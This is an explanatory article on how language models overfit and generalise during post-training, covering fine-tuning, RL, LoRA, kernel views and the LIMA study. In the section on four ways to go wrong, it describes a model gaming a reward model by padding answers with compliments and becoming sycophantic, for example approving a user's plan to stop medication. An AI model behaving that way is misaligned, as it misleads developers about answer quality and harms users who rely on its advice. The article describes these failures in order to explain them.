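# Overfitting and generalisation in the post-training of language models

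## Post-training and the ways it can overfit

Post-training turns a general predictor of text into an assistant or an agent. It follows pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict trillions of words of web pages, books and code, and it uses a small fraction as much data. Developers want the manner or skill shown in the training examples to generalise, which means carrying over to requests for which nobody wrote an example. A model overfits when it improves on the training data, or on the training score, but does not improve, or even gets worse, on what the developer cares about.

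### From base model to assistant

Pre-training produces a base model, which is a probability distribution over continuations of text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program samples one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This procedure does not favour an answer over any other plausible text, so after the question "What is the capital of France?" a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

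Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes post-training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

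Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model is trained on prompts paired with responses worth imitating, written by people or by stronger models, and learns to reply in the format and tone of those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used roughly a million. The SFT set for the chat version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family of late 2025, holds 2,152,112 examples, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). Some developers still prefer a small set. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes gathering more than ten million instruction–response pairs and keeping fewer than 100,000.

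Preference training starts with two or more responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. It trains the model to give answers the judges like more. Developers use the judgements either to train a reward model, which scores new responses, or to adjust the assistant directly. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts. The Olmo 3 chat models used about 260,000 pairs, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

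The third stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards. It uses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or code with tests to pass. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. The trained model solves more problems of this sort, often after a long chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes out before its answer). Tülu 3 used only around 10,000 prompts at this stage.

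These amounts are tiny compared with pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares the two stages for two open models. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pre-training and 37.5 billion in post-training, and Olmo 3 7B on 5.93 trillion and 45 billion. In both cases, post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pre-training.

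The split in computing used to be just as lopsided. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's SFT and 60 for its RL, against 3,640 for the pre-training of GPT-3. That has changed at the largest companies. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL account for 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, and pre-training for 7% (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Much of the extra computing goes into attempts that run for hours and into models that grade them. Even a small set of prompts can use an enormous amount of computing, because the model answers each one many times.

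Developers do not always follow the conventional order of the stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes RL with checkable rewards first and RL on human preferences after it. The boundary with pre-training has also blurred. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of base-model training. A base model of 2026 may already have been trained on many conversations with assistants.

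### What the training optimises

SFT keeps the prediction task of pre-training but counts only the response. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the response tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. D is the dataset, x is a prompt, and y is its response, a string of T tokens. y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is everything in the response before it. π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. 𝔼 is the average over the prompt–response pairs in D, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the tokens in a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss on that response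 is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1. The prompt serves only as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes, so the model is not trained to write users' questions.

RL maximises an expected reward. In the notation of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, the basic objective is

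$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

D now supplies only prompts. The response y is sampled from the model itself, written y ∼ π_θ(· | x), and r(x, y) is the reward for that response, for instance 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not. With this reward, a model that gets a problem right in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on it.

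The two formulas differ in where y comes from. In SFT, somebody else wrote it. In RL, it is on-policy data, meaning a response sampled from the current version of the model being trained ("policy" is the RL word for whatever chooses the actions). On-policy data show what the model does, including its mistakes, whereas a demonstration shows what its author would have done. In large systems the data are only approximately on-policy, because the model changes while its responses are being generated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage after RL in which the model generates all the responses and specialist teacher models rate each token. In this stage, the developers reweight tokens to allow for samples from a slightly older version of the model, and discard tokens whose probability has shifted more than fivefold.

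Training of either kind moves the model's distribution, and KL divergence measures how far. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes i,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose a model opens its replies either with a greeting or without one. Before training (Q), each option has probability 0.5. After training (P), the greeting has probability 0.9 and its absence 0.1. The KL divergence of P from Q is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the direction matters. In RL against a reward model, developers usually subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

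### Three levels of generalisation

Training error is the average loss or rate of mistakes on the training examples. Held-out error is the same measure on examples from the same source that the developer set aside before training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, for instance, trains on 258,622 of the Olmo 3 preference pairs and holds out 1,300. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors, and a gap that widens during training is the textbook sign of overfitting.

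Worsening loss on held-out data is the textbook sign of overfitting, but it does not always mean that further training will make a model's answers worse. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first epoch, yet further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. A likely reason is that the loss measures the probability of one person's exact wording, but a question can have many good answers.

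It helps to ask how far beyond the training data a behaviour has to generalise. The nearest case is new examples of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set. They also recruited new labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

New tasks and formats are further from the training data. More than 96% of the InstructGPT prompts were in English, and few concerned code, but the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This evidence is weaker because the researchers probed these abilities by hand and did not measure them.

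Real use is the hardest level, because nobody controls what users type. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two compilations of academic language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, those models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The academic tasks did not resemble the customers' prompts.

A held-out set can confirm only the first level. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite an image classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. Held-out photographs from the same clinics contain the same ink, so relying on it would raise the classifier's score. To find such flaws, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are inputs designed to check one specific expectation,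 for example by changing a detail that should not matter.

### Four ways to go wrong with a thousand recipes

Take a developer who wants a courteous assistant and trains a base model on 1,000 polite answers to cooking questions.

The model might memorise its training examples. For instance, it might repeat the training answer word for word when asked how to braise leeks, then give the same braising instructions when asked for leek soup. In that case, training error is close to zero but held-out error is high, so a few dozen unseen cooking questions are enough to reveal the problem.

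The model might learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Suppose the developer adds a round of RL with a reward model that has learned to associate politeness with thanks and compliments. The answers fill up with these until they contain hardly any of the recipe. Testing on new cooking questions would not reveal the problem if the developer scored the answers with the same reward model, because those scores would be high too. To detect it, somebody has to read the answers or try to cook from them.

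The model might learn too narrowly. A developer who wants a polite model might get one that is polite about cooking but curt about car repairs, or that stops being polite when the question is in Spanish or inside a spreadsheet. The model would still do well on every test that uses cooking questions in English.

The effects of training might also spread too widely. A model that learns courtesy from cooking data may become eager to please in general, and congratulate a user on a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer may never think to check for this, because nothing in the cooking data mentions medicine. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one narrow domain can carry unsafe advice or excessive flattery into others.

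Whether the last two count as failures depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who trained on the thousand answers to get a courteous assistant would want it to be polite about car repairs too. One who used the same answers to create a special voice for a recipe site would consider that politeness a leak.

### Many models fit the same data

The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters, more than 13 million for every prompt in its SFT set, so many different parameter settings reproduce the demonstrations about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out performance, and they compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They trained image classifiers, language models and medical predictors repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random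 seed. The resulting models performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests.

How a language model generalises from fine-tuning depends on its earlier training as well as on the random seed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Olmo 3, saved at different points in one pre-training run, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more inclined to harmful choices on unrelated questions, and others became slightly safer. The researchers also gave the same mathematics training to copies saved at 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens, which then scored 36.3% and 29.8% respectively on a set of hard science questions. An experiment at Anthropic deliberately steered generalisation by first training two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set in terms of affordability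 and the other in terms of American patriotism. Both models then had identical fine-tuning on the preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* finds that, for a given pair of domains, the amount of unwanted behaviour in the trained domain predicts the amount in the other. The relationship follows roughly the same line across model families and sizes when training updates every layer of the network. However, updating only the last three layers could teach the behaviour in its own domain without the unsafe transfer to the other.

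A model that is polite to everyone, one that is polite only about food, and one that now flatters every user could all answer new cooking questions equally well. The thousand answers do not determine which of these the developer gets.

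## Why a very large model can learn from very little data

According to classical statistics, post-training should produce a model that has memorised its examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews the textbook account, in which a model with few parameters (adjustable numbers) misses real patterns, and a model with many also fits the noise in its sample. As models grow, error on new data therefore falls and then rises again. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements, however inaccurate they are, and may swing wildly between them. Language models are over-parameterised, meaning they have far more parameters than training examples, yet InstructGPT, one such model, answered new customers' requests well.

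### Room to memorise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network's capacity does not determine whether it will memorise its training data. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. An image classifier with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the same network again reached 100% on the training photographs, but it also classified 85.75% of new ones correctly.

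Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages complicated fits, does not explain the difference. When the researchers cropped the photographs at random and penalised large weights, accuracy on new photographs rose only to 89.05%. A larger network fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and still fitted 91% with two regularisers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the functions such a network can reach through training do not form a simple set, so the simplicity of that set cannot explain why the network generalises.

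*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of language models in bits. The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits. A trained model's probabilities for the sequences can be used to encode them in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

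The figure depends on the architecture and on what counts as memory. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to another family of models and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. If the lowest figure holds for larger models, one with 7 billion parameters could store about 5.5 billion bits. Assuming a vocabulary of some 130,000 tokens, a thousand cooking answers of 300 tokens each contain at most about 5 million bits, roughly a thousandth of that capacity.

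Morris and colleagues found that their models, when trained on real text, began to improve on new passages only once the training set exceeded the models' capacity. This may be because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to reuse information between passages. These models started from random weights, whereas post-training starts from a pre-trained model, so the finding does not necessarily mean that a thousand answers are far too few for post-training.

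### How few numbers a task needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom a pre-trained model needs in order to learn a task. They restricted the update to the form

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here θ₀ is the list of D pre-trained weights, and z is a much shorter list of d numbers. P is a fixed random table that converts any change in z into a change in all D weights. Because z starts at zero, training starts from the pre-trained model. Gradient descent then adjusts only z, repeatedly nudging its numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss. Every weight can move, but only along d directions that the researchers drew at random, without reference to the task.

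They repeated the training with different values of d and looked for the smallest one that reached 90% of the ordinary fine-tuning score. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. This value of d is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension for that model.

One of the tasks, MRPC, is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,700 training pairs. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach the 90% target on MRPC, and these take up less than a kilobyte. It needed 774 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. The 90% target is easier than it sounds, since guessing gets at least half of such yes-or-no answers right.

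Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. RoBERTa-Base, the smaller version, needed 896 on MRPC, and the trend held across more than a dozen models, although these also differed in their training. To test the effect of pre-training more directly, Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. It kept falling, even though none of the tasks was part of the pre-training. Given a good pre-trained model, a new task can be described very briefly, which is also the idea behind Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity in bits.

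A short description limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. If a computer stores each of the d numbers in a fixed number of bits, training can return only a limited number of different models. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that one of them fits m examples by luck. This reasoning leads to the bound

$$L(f) \le \hat{L}(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

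L(f) is the error rate of the model f on new examples, L̂(f) is its error rate on the m training examples, and O(·) omits a constant factor. For MRPC, the square root of 207/3,700 is 0.24. Replacing d with all 355 million parameters gives about 310, which is too large to constrain the error rate, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

The bound applies only if the developer trained the model inside the small subspace and the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover new topics or formats. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight without restricting the model to a subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues left open whether the model ends up close to one anyway.

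Similar results exist for models that reason in text. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often work almost as well as full fine-tuning when large models are trained with RL. Such small updates worked less well with other training methods or smaller models.

### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most widely used way to fine-tune a model with few trained numbers. A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are large rectangular tables. LoRA freezes each matrix W₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

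$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. At rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Training also adjusts the directions of the correction, whereas P fixes them at random.

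A low rank alone does not prevent memorisation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, a rank-16 correction to all the main matrices contains about 40 million numbers. Even at one bit each, these numbers could hold eight copies of the thousand cooking answers.

A low rank can limit how much a model learns from more demanding data. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. After four epochs, the model solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, reached 49.7% at best. In mathematics, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, with 62.4% against 64.2%.

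"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also examined how full training changed the weights when a model continued its pre-training on code. Capturing 90% of the variation in those changes would take a rank 10 to 100 times higher than developers typically choose for LoRA. This is compatible with small intrinsic dimensions, because a low-rank solution may exist even if full training arrives at a higher-rank one.

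### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear change

If training moves the weights only a little, a standard approximation from calculus describes what happens to the model's outputs:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here f(x; θ) is one output for the input x, such as the score of the word "great" as the next word. The gradient ∇f lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In this approximation, the gradient at the starting weights acts as a fixed list of features of the input, and fine-tuning only chooses how much each feature counts.

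The effect of training on one input x′ on the output for another input x then depends on how far their features overlap:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. When it is large for two inputs, training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the other, and when it is zero, the other response stays the same. Pre-training produced θ₀, so it also determined which responses will change together.

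Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this account on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-Base, using 16 or 64 examples for each possible answer. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that uses only the frozen gradient features. The frozen features did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. On the sentiment of film reviews, with 16 examples per answer, they gave 88.3% accuracy and fine-tuning gave 89.0%. Fine-tuning itself also behaved roughly linearly on 8 of the 14 tasks, by a loose standard that required the linear approximation to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

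The account worked best when the task resembled pre-training. For film reviews, the prompt added "It was" and a blank for the model to fill with "great" or "terrible". For sorting questions by type, the prompt added only a colon, and the frozen features reached 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. In such cases the existing features are not enough, and the model has to form new ones during training, a process called feature learning.

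Whether the linear approximation holds also depends on the size of the training steps. On news topics the frozen features were good enough, but the best fine-tuning run used a learning rate too high for the approximation to hold. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can keep fine-tuning in the linear regime by penalising distance from the pre-trained weights. Without this or a similar restraint, the approximation may fail during a long run.

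### The smallest update that fits

A linear model with two features shows how a behaviour can spread to new inputs. Suppose one training input has features (3, 1), and training must raise its output by 1. Any change (a, b) to the weights will do this if 3a + b = 1. For example, training could add 1 to the second weight alone, or 1/3 to the first alone.

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features of the training input, so the total change is a multiple of (3, 1). To fit the example, the multiple has to be 0.1, because 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1, so the total change is (0.3, 0.1). This is the smallest change that fits the example, measured as a straight-line distance from the starting weights.

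For an input with only the first feature, (3, 0), the output rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. For an input with only the second, (0, 1), it rises by 0.1. The training example contained both features and gave no information about which one mattered, but the update mostly changed the output for the stronger one.

Pre-training determines which features are strong in a language model. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to answer cooking questions courteously. If "someone is asking for help" is a strong feature of those questions and "this is about food" is a weak one, the courtesy would carry over to questions about car repairs. If the strengths were reversed, it would stay mostly with questions about food. Experiments are needed to show whether real models favour the more general solution.

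A contrasting example can override the difference in strength. If the training set also contains the input (3, 0), and its output must stay the same, the only change that fits both examples is (0, 1), so the behaviour depends entirely on the second feature.

The size of an update is a poor predictor of how well it generalises when the features differ. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method to fit a set of handwritten digits exactly, and it misclassified 1.2% of new digits. Preprocessing the images with a filter gave better features, which cut the error to 0.6% even though the size of the smallest exact fit rose from about 220 to 390.

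### When fitting mistakes does little harm

Training data contain mistakes, so a model that fits every example exactly also fits the mistakes. Benign overfitting is when such a model still performs well on new data.

Extending the linear example shows how this is possible. Suppose n training inputs share a feature of size 3, and each also has a private feature of size 1, such as an odd turn of phrase, that no other input has. A new input has the shared feature but none of the private ones. The smallest update that raises all n training outputs by 1 raises the new input's output by 9n/(9n + 1). That is 0.9 for one example, as before, and 0.9999 for a thousand.

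Suppose that only one of the thousand outputs has to rise, because that example is labelled wrongly. The output for a new input then rises by 9/(9n + 1), or about 0.001. The other 999 outputs have to stay the same, so the weight on the shared feature barely changes. The update fits the mistake mostly through that example's private feature, which new inputs lack. A mistake affects new inputs much more if many examples contain it. With 100 wrong labels among the thousand, the output for a new input rises by about 0.1.

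Overfitting is benign only under certain conditions, which Lavie and colleagues describe for linear regression. The real pattern must lie mostly along strong features, there must be many weak features to absorb the noise, and training must find the exact fit with the smallest weights. Overfitting is worst when a model has just enough parameters to fit the data, because the only exact fit may then need enormous weights to reproduce the noise. With more parameters, the error on new data falls again, a pattern called double descent.

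In a middle case, tempered overfitting, predictions remain roughly right but the noise makes them noticeably worse. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues were closer to this. When the researchers randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) extend the explanation to networks that form new features during training. They prove that some directions of error on the training set have no effect on predictions for new inputs, so noise in those directions is harmless. In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, which is far from the linear regime, but their formula still predicted the changes in test outputs from the changes in training outputs, with a correlation of 0.991. The exact version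 of the result requires a squared-error loss, while SFT uses a logarithmic one.

### Does a higher rank cause overfitting?

If gradient descent finds small updates that generalise, extra parameters should do little harm, and a LoRA of high rank should be about as safe as one of low rank. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers a correction to a matrix with d rows and d columns, learned from n examples. Let r* be the rank that the task needs. Once r exceeds r*, his theory says that the excess error, which is the loss above that of the best possible correction, grows in proportion to

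$$\frac{rd}{n}$$

With d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, this quantity is 3.3 at rank 8 and 26 at rank 64. The result assumes that the ideal correction has rank r*, that the loss curves upwards around it in every direction, and that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss.

In full fine-tuning, r = d and the quantity is about 1,700, yet full fine-tuning often works well on small datasets. Arunan J attributes this to implicit bias, gradient descent's tendency to find fits that generalise, and argues that this explanation does not apply to LoRA. A theorem by Malladi and colleagues suggests that it sometimes does. Where fine-tuning is nearly linear, LoRA of sufficient rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning, so it should spread a behaviour in almost the same way.

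Two theorems in *Tight Sample Complexity* also contradict each other, as worded, when r is much larger than r*. One states that any method that returns a rank-r correction has a worst-case error of at least order rd/n. The other describes a method whose error depends on r* and does not grow with r. If the second is right, a high rank is harmful only with some training methods.

Arunan J's own experiments only partly support the theory. He fine-tuned two small models on 500 examples, at ranks from 1 to 128. RoBERTa-Base's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.0% at rank 32 to 64.8% at rank 128. On the same task, the smaller DistilBERT's loss rose only from 0.385 at rank 8 to 0.403 at rank 64, although rd/n grew eightfold. He used the same learning rate for every rank, so unstable training may have caused the drop at rank 128. Biderman and colleagues had found LoRA very sensitive to the learning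 rate and searched for a good one.

Biderman and colleagues found that scores on new programming problems rose with rank up to 256. At higher ranks, performance tended to get worse on unrelated tests of common sense and science, which measure how much the model has forgotten. *Tight Sample Complexity* also incorrectly cites them as having found that generalisation gets worse beyond a certain rank. Their results give no reason to expect overfitting from a high rank when there is plenty of data and the learning rate is well chosen, but it remains possible with a few hundred examples and default settings.

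### What changes when the output is text

Most of this theory and evidence concerns models that choose one label from a short list. An assistant chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, so small changes can add up. If fine-tuning creates a 1% chance at each token of starting a compliment, about 95% of 300-token answers will contain at least one. A limit on the average error per token does not rule this out. Malladi and colleagues proved theorems that also cover models that write from left to right, but their experiments used only a model that fills in missing words.

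Errors are also harder to define in text. The loss on held-out demonstrations can get worse while the answers improve, as happened with InstructGPT, so developers could not use a guarantee about that loss to decide when to stop training. The bounds are also harder to apply to RL, because they assume a fixed set of independent examples, and on-policy data change as the model learns.

The linear theory can predict how far a behaviour will spread if the strengths of the model's features are known. Its biggest gap is that it does not explain how to work out from the pre-training data which features a model will have or how strong they will be. A developer with a thousand polite cooking answers still has to train the model on them and then ask it about car repairs to find out whether the politeness spreads.

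## What supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an assistant with 1,000 examples, far fewer than InstructGPT's 13,000. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why so few were enough. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use with users. On this view, a base model can already write helpful answers, along with forum rants, exam papers and everything else in its training data, and SFT makes the helpful answers its default.

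### A thousand examples

The researchers started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They collected 750 prompts with responses from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, took 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote another 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

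Only the Alpaca comparison kept the base model the same, so the other comparisons also reflect differences in pre-training. The workers chose the response they preferred, which is a poor test of whether a calculation or a date was right. Each system also answered each prompt only once, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often make LIMA respond poorly.

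A smaller experiment gives more direct support. LIMA's original training set contained only single exchanges, and the researchers rated 45.2% of the model's replies in ten test conversations as excellent. After they added 30 longer conversations to the training set, that share rose to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so it had probably learned most of that skill in pre-training.

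### Style saturates before skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time, and accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

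The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by cause. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 100 examples were enough to remove most of the formatting errors that training could remove. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set of 7,500.

A preference test can fail to detect a difference in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time.

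Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Some questions needed two steps, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. Training on the events raised the base model's score on the two-step questions from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first practised reasoning through such questions improved from 27% to 55%. The researchers conclude that post-training for reasoning helps a model learn and use new knowledge. However, the gains of 25 and 28 points are almost equal, so most of the second model's advantage existed before it was trained on the events. The practice helped more when the prompt described the event. The model without it then scored 34%, and the model with it scored 71%.

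### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate and measure the superficial part of post-training. They counted a change as superficial if a model could acquire it through its output layer alone, the last matrix in the network, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained the output layer to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's post-trained version.

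| Test | Size | Base model | New output layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all the improvement in safety but only 53% to 62% of the improvement in maths. In one problem about pastry prices, the model with the new layer set out its working as Llama 2 Chat did and priced each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

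The two models' probabilities differed most over the first ten or so tokens of a response, and the new layer removed nearly all of the difference in those tokens. This may explain the safety result, since the opening words often determine whether a response is a refusal.

The output layer is a debatable place to draw the line. In Llama 2 7B, that layer has about 131 million weights, many more than a typical LoRA update. A much smaller change elsewhere in the network might add more mathematical ability.

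### The length of the shortest program

Researchers have cited good prompts, small training sets and small changes to the weights as evidence that adapting a model is easy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare all three by treating each as part of a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. In GSM8K, the inputs are maths problems, and an output scores 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it does not. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. For a target score δ, such as 70%, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

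$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This length is probably enormous for GSM8K, because the program has to include everything needed to understand English and do arithmetic. The next step is to give the program free use of a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program P_θ can access the model's weights, and their size does not count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without access to the weights but only a short one with it.

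No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on the shortest program's length. The researchers built three kinds of program. Some stored a prompt with a few worked examples, some stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them when run, and others stored the weights of a LoRA adapter. They compressed the prompts and training examples, and didn't count the code of standard Python libraries towards a program's length.

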